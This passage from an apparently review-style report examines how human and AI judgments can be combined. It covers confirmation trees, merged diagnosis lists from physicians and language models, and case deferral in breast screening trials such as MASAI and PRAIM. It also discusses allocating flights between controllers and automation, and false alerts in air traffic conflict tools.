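An obvious objection is that the tree uses up to two people per case and advice only one, so the second person may explain the gain. An earlier paper answers part of this. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tree with a majority vote in which two people judge a case and a third breaks any tie. In six datasets, two of them on skin cancer, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The average number of people per case is

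2 − [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)] for the tree and 3 − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] for the vote.

With people at 80% and the AI at 85%, that is 1.29 people against 2.32.

Extra people alone therefore do not explain the result. Voting helps a group of people less than it would if their errors were independent, because people often make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, majority voting raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5%, but it could have reached 75.6% if errors had been independent. An AI makes somewhat different errors, and in five of the six datasets people's answers were more closely correlated with each other than with the AI's. In all six, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree.

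Neither paper compares the tree with advice that involves the same number of people. In a fair comparison, a doctor would see the AI's advice, could revise the answer, and would pass the case to a second doctor if the disagreement remained. The formulas allow a rough estimate of how this would perform. With the same acceptance rates and the realistic tiebreakers, it would be right 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the tree, and would need a second doctor in 21% of cases rather than 29%. The estimate assumes that tiebreakers do equally well on the disagreements that remain after the advice, which may be harder. Even so, it supports the objection, because most of the tree's advantage over advice seems to come from having someone else settle the disagreement, and little from keeping the first person unaware of the AI's answer.

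The tree's advantage over advice also depends on which colleague breaks the ties. In the five datasets where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, the least accurate third gained 17 points more from the tree than from advice when a top performer broke the ties. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, everyone did 1 to 3.3 points worse with the tree than with advice. Averaged over all possible colleagues, the tree's advantage was 8.0 points for the least accurate third and 1.9 for the most accurate.

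By adjusting the AI's threshold in the tree, a hospital can trade missed cancers against false alarms without asking its doctors to become more or less cautious. If the AI flags every case, one person's suspicion is enough for a final "yes", because both people must say "no" to overrule the AI. If it flags nothing, both people must be suspicious for a "yes". The hospital can choose a threshold between these extremes.

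### Merging lists of diagnoses

Most diagnoses call for an open-ended answer rather than a yes or no. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined such answers from doctors and language models. The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals submit and solve cases. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, gave 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for every case.

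Two lists can name the same disease in different words, so the researchers first matched every diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The first diagnosis on a list earned one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or AI that produced the list, added up the points for each diagnosis, and ranked the diagnoses by their totals. They set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest. Weights were higher for right answers, especially those that other members of the group had missed. All physicians shared one weight, because many had solved only a few cases.

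Suppose the physician's weight is 1 and the model's is 1.2. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, so pneumonia gets 1.2 points and the clot gets 0.6. If the physician ranks the clot first, its total rises to 1.6 and it tops the merged list. If the physician's first choice is not on the model's list, it gets only 1 point, so pneumonia stays first and the physician's diagnosis comes second.

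Combining one physician's judgment with one model's gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Advice rarely achieves this synergy when the AI is the stronger partner. Groups with several physicians did better still. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Combining judgments helped because physicians and models made different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those, most often in first place. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, though two models did so more often. An open question helps because wrong answers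 can differ, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses rarely match, while the right one collects points from several lists.

No physician saw a model's answer or a merged list, so none had to decide whether to act on one. A doctor who received a merged list as advice might neglect it like any other advice. The platform's editors had also chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gain as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. Learning the weights requires a record of performance on past cases, though equal weights generally worked too.

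A simpler scheme sets the weights by seniority. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the AI's probability counted for 70% of the score with junior doctors and 50% with senior ones. The task was to spot fetuses that lack the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Senior doctors alone were right 96.8% of the time, the AI alone 97% and the combination 98.1%. The test had only 100 cases, so the improvement is about one case.

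### Does the gain survive stronger models?

The five models in the study by Zöller and colleagues are now several generations old, and differences among them suggest that adding a physician helps less as models improve. It helped the weakest model most and the best model least. The published rates imply that the weakest model listed the right diagnosis in 46% of cases, and that either it or an individual physician did so in about 66%. For the best model, the figures were 66% and 76%. A physician could therefore add up to 20 percentage points to the weakest model but only about 10 to the best, and less than 5 to a model that missed 5% of diagnoses.

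The room for improvement depends on how often physicians know the answers that the model misses. Across the five models, the share of missed answers that physicians knew fell from 38% to 30% as the models improved, probably because better models miss mainly the hard cases.

The result also depends on the rule for combining judgments. The tree gives people the same influence however accurate the AI becomes. If the AI were right 97% of the time and people 80%, the tree would be right only 95% of the time even with independent errors, because two people would overrule the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A weighted merger can give the physician's judgment less weight as the AI improves. At the extreme, it ignores the physician and performs the same as the AI alone.

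Evidence from other tasks suggests that people still know things that newer models miss. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 items from eight datasets on safety-related judgments. Groups of people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the items. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. The rules the researchers tried for passing items to people did not consistently improve accuracy across tasks. The AI was wrong on more than a third of the items, so these results are weak evidence about tasks where it is rarely wrong.

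### Which opinion should come first?

A middle course is to collect two separate judgments and then show the doctor both. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. They used the same six cases and scoring as the 2024 trial in which an ordinary chat window had barely helped. In one group, the AI analysed each case before the doctor did, and in the other, the doctor answered first and then saw the AI's analysis. The AI also wrote a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis, which doctors could discuss before giving a final answer.

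Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its judgment first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. The difference between the pairs and the AI alone was not statistically significant, but the AI's figure is based on only 30 answers, so this doesn't show that they were equally good. The trial found that the pairs did better than doctors alone, with no sign that they also did better than the AI alone.

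These gains are much larger than in the 2024 trial, and Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, because every doctor now saw a complete analysis instead of having to ask for one. But the doctors were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Also, the 75% is the second group's own score before they saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate control group, so their improvement to 82% includes whatever they would have gained by reconsidering their answers without it.

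The trial doesn't show which order is better. The 3-point difference has a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared using an AI while working on a case to consulting it afterwards, and doctors' accuracy rose in both groups.

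Doctors should do better when they see the AI's opinion first if this makes them defer to it more, as other experiments have found, and if the AI is usually right. In signal detection terms, the order may change doctors' willingness to accept advice more than their ability to judge it. Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately give any doctor wrong advice, so their trial can't show how much harm the same deference would do with a weaker AI. Even when the AI's opinion came second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

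Order affected the AI as well. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. Its second opinion therefore partly repeated the doctor's, and a doctor who took the agreement as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice. Designers could prevent this by having the model analyse the case in a separate session that doesn't include the doctor's answer.

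## Dividing the cases between people and AI

When a rule combines separate judgments, at least one person still has to judge every case. In breast screening, radiologists therefore spend most of their time on mammograms that show no cancer. Many countries are short of radiologists. An AI that could pick out the clearly healthy women would let radiologists concentrate on the others.

The AI first gives every case a score. Clear cases may then get one reader instead of two, a quicker look, or no human reading at all, while uncertain or high-risk cases get more human attention. Under strict deferral, the AI decides the clear cases by itself. In the two largest tests in real screening programmes, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

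### When to send a case to a person

To keep errors as low as possible, a case *x* should go to the person when

E[*L*(person) | *x*] < E[*L*(AI) | *x*],

that is, when the person's expected error on cases like *x* is lower than the AI's. A common shortcut is to send people the cases that the AI is unsure about. But the AI's uncertainty is a reason to involve a person only if the person would do better, and some cases are hard for both. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch simulation on more than 40,000 past mammograms in which the AI decided only when it was confident. Radiologists' workload fell by 38%, but recall and cancer detection did not change. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms that the AI was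 unsure about.

In screening, the rule must also depend on how many false alarms the programme would accept to find one more cancer. Suppose it would accept 30, and that two of 10,000 women with very low AI scores, whom the AI would clear, have cancer. A radiologist would find one of the two cancers but raise 100 false alarms, which is more than the programme would accept, so it is better to leave these women to the AI. Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 women with middling scores have cancer, and that a radiologist would find 80 of them and raise 1,000 false alarms. The programme would accept up to 2,400 false alarms to find 80 cancers, so these women should go to the radiologist.

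The same reasoning applies at the top of the scale, where the AI would recall everyone. A radiologist should check these women if the benefit of preventing false alarms outweighs the harm of wrongly dismissing some cancers.

In general, if the AI would clear a woman with score *z*, the rule sends her to a radiologist when

*w* · *π*(*z*) · *s*(*z*) > [1 − *π*(*z*)] · *f*(*z*).

Here *w* is the number of false alarms the programme would accept to find one more cancer, and *π* is the share of women with that score who have cancer. The radiologist would recall a share *s* of the women with cancer and a share *f* of those without it. The programme has to choose *w*, but it can estimate the other three from past cases if it has recorded the AI's score, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis for each woman.

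The estimates are least certain at low scores, where cancers are rare. They can also go out of date when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, a widely studied mammography AI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A programme that kept its old cut-offs after such an update would unintentionally change how it divided the cases.

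### Simulations on past mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated deferral with data from the German screening programme. The AI cleared mammograms that scored below a lower threshold and flagged those above an upper one, and a radiologist read the rest. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers with a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. Dividing the cases achieved synergy, raising sensitivity to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%. The AI could help despite being less accurate overall because it was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms where it was confident, and it correctly cleared 63% of all examinations.

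The only cancers in the data were those the screening programme had found, so the simulation could not measure how well the AI would detect cancers that both readers had missed. It also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as they had read them among all the others. Vara, the company that developed the AI, paid for the study.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns when to defer to clinicians without any change to the diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and Nature Medicine published the final version in 2023. CoDoC's only input for a new case is the AI's score. It uses past cases to estimate how the scores are distributed in four groups, defined by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician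 flagged it. It then calculates the scores at which clinicians do better than the AI.

When there are few past cases, many pairs of thresholds fit them equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing clinicians with the AI. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but with small ones the smoothed rule did better on new cases.

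The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women. It counted every cancer found within 39 months, which is why all the sensitivities in the table are low.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers and arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers and arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% |

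CoDoC reduced the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7, with about a fifth fewer false alarms than normal double reading and slightly higher sensitivity. A version that deferred to one reader had slightly higher specificity than double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, about 3 points lower. The preprint nevertheless describes this version as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. The study treated a loss of up to 5 points in sensitivity as acceptable, which is generous when the purpose is to find cancer.

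Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that decide from a chest X-ray who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. With three of them, deferral still improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, so these pairs achieved synergy. Deferral did not help the two best systems. Even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test cases, it barely improved on the AI alone, because there were almost no scores at which the radiologists did better. A rule that also used the X-ray might find cases where they do, since two patients with the same score can differ in ways that matter to a radiologist.

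### Risk scores in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a division of cases on women attending ordinary screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on 105,934 women in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned half of them to standard double reading and half to reading with Transpara. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

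Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, a group that made up 7.2% of the total. The readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were to turn on these marks only after examining the images themselves. The software labelled the highest-scoring 1.2% as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

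| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. A greater willingness to recall women can't explain the extra cancers detected, because that would also have increased false alarms.

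Radiologists still had to reject many of the AI's warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women labelled as extra-high risk, despite the instruction. If the programme had automatically recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 7.2% of women instead of 2.1%.

The trial tested two changes at once, because the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and also advised them. Hernström and colleagues wanted the AI's scores to make readers less suspicious of low-risk mammograms and more suspicious of high-risk ones. This uses automation bias deliberately, but a reader may overlook a cancer that received a low score. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only histological type that the AI group detected less often, but the difference (31 against 40) could be due to chance.

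*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, a later analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because that range includes no difference, the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

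The trial's results may not carry over to every screening programme. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, and most read over 5,000 a year. A less practised reader might do worse as the only person to look at a mammogram.

### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

The German PRAIM study was over four times as large, but it wasn't randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Germany, and each could choose between the normal viewing software and a viewer with Vara's AI. The AI group was the 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using the AI viewer.

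The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms, 57% of all examinations, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a safety net. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help, and if he or she judged it unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it. Unlike the Swedish risk scores, the alert could not influence the first reading.

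In the AI group, the safety net produced 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases had cancer, though the second reader might have noticed some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

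The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. The worklist showed the normal tag before they opened a mammogram, so some read the tagged ones in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. That software had better tools for examining a suspicious area and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. The control group therefore received more suspicious mammograms, which would make the AI look worse at finding cancer even if it had no effect.

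To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues compared women whose mammograms had the same tag and the same pair of readers, giving most weight to those who could easily have ended up in either group. Before this correction, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease.

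Several checks support the adjusted figures. In one, a made-up treatment that should have had no effect appeared to have almost none. But the method can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. For example, if some radiologists changed viewers after noticing something suspicious in an image, the tag would not show it. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that the AI caused the improvement, though it is more representative because it included many sites, readers and makes of X-ray machine.

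### More cancers found, and the question of overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. *Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, so the woman has surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. The main worry is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread.

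In PRAIM, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. Detection of invasive cancer rose by only 7.8%, and the confidence interval includes zero. The Swedish results look better, because 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and the AI group had no more low-grade DCIS than the control group. But 33 of those 53 were grade I, which tends to grow most slowly.

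Published rates from the Swedish follow-up imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of this difference. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later, which screening is meant to find early, or cancers that would never have been found.

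These two explanations predict different results in later screening rounds. If the AI found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, and the two groups' totals should converge. If the AI found harmless cancers, the gap in totals should remain. Until those results are available, the rise in sensitivity is also ambiguous, because finding harmless cancers at screening raises sensitivity too.

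The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues more confidently that the additional Swedish cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. We would expect those features if the AI found dangerous cancers early, but slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble also tend to be small and confined to the breast.

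### What a comparison with double reading can show

MASAI and PRAIM, the best evidence from practice in mammography, compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. They show augmentation, and MASAI also shows a large saving of labour, but neither had an AI-alone arm, so they can't show synergy. The simulations by Leibig and colleagues and by Dvijotham and colleagues compared radiologists alone, AI alone and the two combined. They found synergy, but no radiologist in them worked with the AI. The best evidence of synergy in mammography therefore comes from simulations.

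An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists. But the AI alone did only the first reading. When it flagged a mammogram, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman.

Researchers could use the Swedish trial's data to estimate how well Transpara would have done alone, since they have a score for nearly every woman in the AI group and know who was diagnosed within two years. But the estimate would be biased against the AI. If a radiologist dismissed a cancer that the AI had flagged, and the cancer caused no symptoms within two years, researchers would count the AI's warning as a false alarm.

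### Who reads the cases left over

Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, which gives some indication of what full deferral might do. The AI group's detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate was 15% lower. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with normal tags and found only 20 cancers among them, so most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms.

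The saving would have delayed the diagnosis of those 20 women. They are about 1% of the women with cancer in the AI group, and a programme would have to decide openly whether that is acceptable. It would also need a way to notice if the AI began to clear more cancers, for instance after a change of X-ray equipment. With no human reading, the programme might discover such an error only through interval cancers, up to two or three years later. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would help, but cancers are so rare among them that the sample would have to be very large.

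Deferral would also leave radiologists with mammograms that are more likely to show cancer and take longer to read. In PRAIM, cancer was found in 14 of every 1,000 mammograms without a normal tag, compared with 6 in 1,000 overall. Those without the tag took 67 seconds to read on average, compared with 39 seconds for those tagged normal. The tagged mammograms made up 59% of the AI group's examinations but only about 46% of the reading time, so deferral would save a smaller share of reading time than of readings.

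Nobody knows how well radiologists would read mammograms if the easy cases were removed. The simulations assume they would read each remaining mammogram just as before. They might become more alert, knowing that cancer was more common among these cases, or they might recall more women and tire sooner. Over the years, they could lose skill if they rarely saw a normal breast. A trial of full deferral would have to measure these effects directly.

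### Trials and decisions in 2026

In November 2026, the NHS launched a larger trial than either of these, called EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had begun by early December. According to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), the trial tests at 30 sites whether software can replace the second human reader. This division is simpler than the Swedish one because every woman gets one human reading and one AI reading, whatever her risk. The trial could show whether one radiologist with AI matches two without it, which the NHS needs to know to save labour, but that comparison would again not test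 for synergy.

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack staff, and that randomised trials are also under way in Norway and Australia. Ireland's Health Service Executive said in October 2026 that it was "exploring" the technology, citing rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers take the X-rays, so software that reads them would do little to ease that shortage. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

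### Giving whole flights to automation

In air traffic control, automation has usually taken over one function at a time for all flights, such as detecting conflicts and later perhaps proposing solutions. The alternative is to divide the flights, giving the computer every function for some and leaving the others entirely to the controller. The control centre at Maastricht, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing such a system. Computers would control simple, routine flights, and controllers would keep the complex ones in the same airspace.

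De Rooij (2025), in a dissertation at Delft University of Technology called *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, studied how to divide flights between the controller and the computer, often in experiments with professional controllers from Maastricht. De Rooij argues that automating one function after another gradually turns the controller into a bored supervisor who loses track of the traffic and then faces sudden peaks of work. If each flight is instead assigned entirely to the controller or the computer, controllers keep doing their full job for fewer aircraft, and it is always clear who is in charge of each flight.

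The deferral rule is harder to apply to air traffic than to mammograms because flights affect one another. Whether one woman has cancer has no bearing on the next woman's mammogram, so a screening programme can apply the rule to each case separately and add up the errors. How difficult a flight is to manage depends mainly on the other aircraft around it. A routine flight can become difficult when a nearby aircraft turns to avoid a storm, and any instruction to one aircraft can create a conflict with another.

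Dividing the flights therefore creates a new problem, the *mixed conflict*, in which the controller directs one aircraft and the computer directs the other. Suppose the two aircraft are heading for the same point at the same level. If the controller and the computer each tell their own aircraft to climb, the conflict remains. They need to share their planned instructions or follow a rule for which aircraft gives way.

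The number of possible mixed conflicts depends on how the flights are divided. If the computer controls *m* of *n* flights and people control the rest, there are *m*(*n* − *m*) mixed pairs, with one aircraft under each. With 20 flights split evenly, 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed. If the computer controls only two of the 20, the number falls to 36. Most pairs never come near each other, so a good division can assign the aircraft that do either to the computer or to people.

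The controllers in the experiments wanted a division of this kind. In an early simulation, they could choose which flights to hand over, and they mostly ignored the computer's suggestions. Most rejected giving the computer one sector and the controller another, and preferred to divide flights by how much the flights interacted. In another experiment, controllers saw snapshots of real traffic with one flight added and rated how complex that flight was. Their ratings differed in detail, but they reliably picked out the simplest and most complex flights, so de Rooij concludes that one scheme may suit all controllers.

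The last and most realistic experiment compared allocating flights by their interactions with allocating them by traffic flow. Controllers preferred allocation by interactions, which also made the traffic slightly more efficient. The experiment also showed that the computer should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres. Otherwise the two handle similar flights differently, which makes mixed conflicts more likely.

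De Rooij's complexity ratings indicate which flights controllers find difficult. Unlike CoDoC's estimates, they don't indicate which cases a person would handle better than the computer, which is what the deferral rule requires. A flight can be simple for both controller and computer, or so complex that the computer would do better. Applying the rule properly would require replaying the same traffic many times under different allocations and comparing delays and losses of separation for the whole sector, because the effect of moving one flight from the controller to the computer depends on who controls the flights around it.

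## False alarms and unreliable advice in air and road traffic control

Most tools in today's air traffic control rooms warn the controller of a possible conflict or suggest a solution, and the controller decides whether to act. Their value depends on how often they are wrong and whether the controller can recognize the errors.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in real conflict, and that a tool catches 99% of conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. Among a million pairs, it flags 990 of the 1,000 conflicts and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe pairs, so only 9% of its alerts are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

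*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*],

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of conflicts that the tool catches and *f* the share of safe pairs that it flags. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*. Catching every conflict would raise it only from 9.0% to 9.1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the tool would have to flag no more than about one safe pair in 1,000.

The US conflict probe, which warns controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, had a similar problem. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed tests of it by Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) engineers. Recorded traffic contains few conflicts, because controllers have already resolved them, so the engineers shifted flights in time to create some. One test used about 17,000 encounters near Washington, in which two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet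 of each other. The version then in use caught about 92% of the conflicts, but it also flagged about 8% of the far more numerous harmless encounters, so only about one alert in ten was real.

Better settings reduced the number of false alerts for every real one from nine to four. This was the best result from 30 trial runs, and that run may not have been the best at catching conflicts. In a second test, near Chicago, the share of alerts that were real also doubled, from 12% to 24.5%. But the change tested there left out encounters in which an aircraft had strayed well off its route, so part of that gain came from not counting the hardest cases.

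The percentage of correct answers is as poor a guide here as in breast screening. The Washington probe was right about 92% of the time if giving no alert for a harmless encounter counts as a right answer, and about 10% of the time if it doesn't. The first figure depends on an arbitrary choice of what to count as an encounter. Few controllers would worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, and including more such pairs makes any tool look better. The share of alerts that are real doesn't have this weakness, because it leaves out the cases in which the tool gave no alert.

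### Missed conflicts against false alerts

A tool's designers can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence of a conflict, but the tool will then miss more real conflicts. The table shows this trade-off for the tool in the first example, assuming that the tool gives each pair a danger score and that the scores of conflicts and safe pairs follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Conflicts caught, of 1,000 | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
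|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | about 59,000 | 2% |
| 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 950 | 50 | about 1,300 | 42% |
| 900 | 100 | about 370 | 71% |

Moving from the third row to the second catches 40 more conflicts and adds about 217 false alerts for each one. Moving from the second to the first catches nine more and adds more than 5,000 false alerts for each. Whether the extra alerts are worthwhile depends on what else would catch the conflict. A missed alert matters less if the controller has probably seen the problem already, or if another alert will follow later.

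Looking further ahead also produces more false alerts, because small forecast errors grow over time. If the tool misestimates an aircraft's speed by 12 knots, the predicted position is off by 0.4 nautical miles after 2 minutes, but by 3 nautical miles after 15. Two aircraft predicted to pass 7 nautical miles apart in 15 minutes could come within 4, which is less than the minimum of 5. To catch such cases, the tool must flag every pair predicted to pass within 8 nautical miles, and many of those will pass safely. With a 2-minute warning, the tool could use a margin of only 0.4 nautical miles, but the controller would have little time to act.

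US controllers have therefore had two separate tools. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's present speed and heading 2 to 3 minutes ahead and warns controllers by flashing the aircraft's labels on the radar screen. The other tool, the probe, also uses flight plans. When Rein and colleagues wrote, its warnings appeared only on the display of the data controller, who plans ahead while the radar controller directs the aircraft. The FAA wanted to show them to the radar controller too, but controllers generally thought the probe raised too many false alerts, and it could distract them.

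A tool can ease the trade-off by showing how likely a conflict is. The probe shows a red number when it predicts that two aircraft will lose separation, and a yellow one when it predicts an overlap only between the wider zones that allow for each aircraft straying from its expected path. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, cite research from 1988 in which people made better use of alerts labelled as possible, likely or urgent. Such labels help a busy controller choose which alert to check first, though they don't make the tool more accurate.

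### Do controllers stop responding?

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore real ones or respond late. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, and investigators have partly blamed it for some aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in radar records of 495 conflict alerts from US control centres (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). They checked whether each alert was real, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and when.

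Of the alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. An earlier version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found no link between a centre's rate of false alerts and losses of separation.

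This is good evidence about real work, but it covers only five centres, and comparing so few could easily miss a modest effect. The result also may not hold where false alerts are much more common. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them false, so experience would give controllers there almost no reason to respond.

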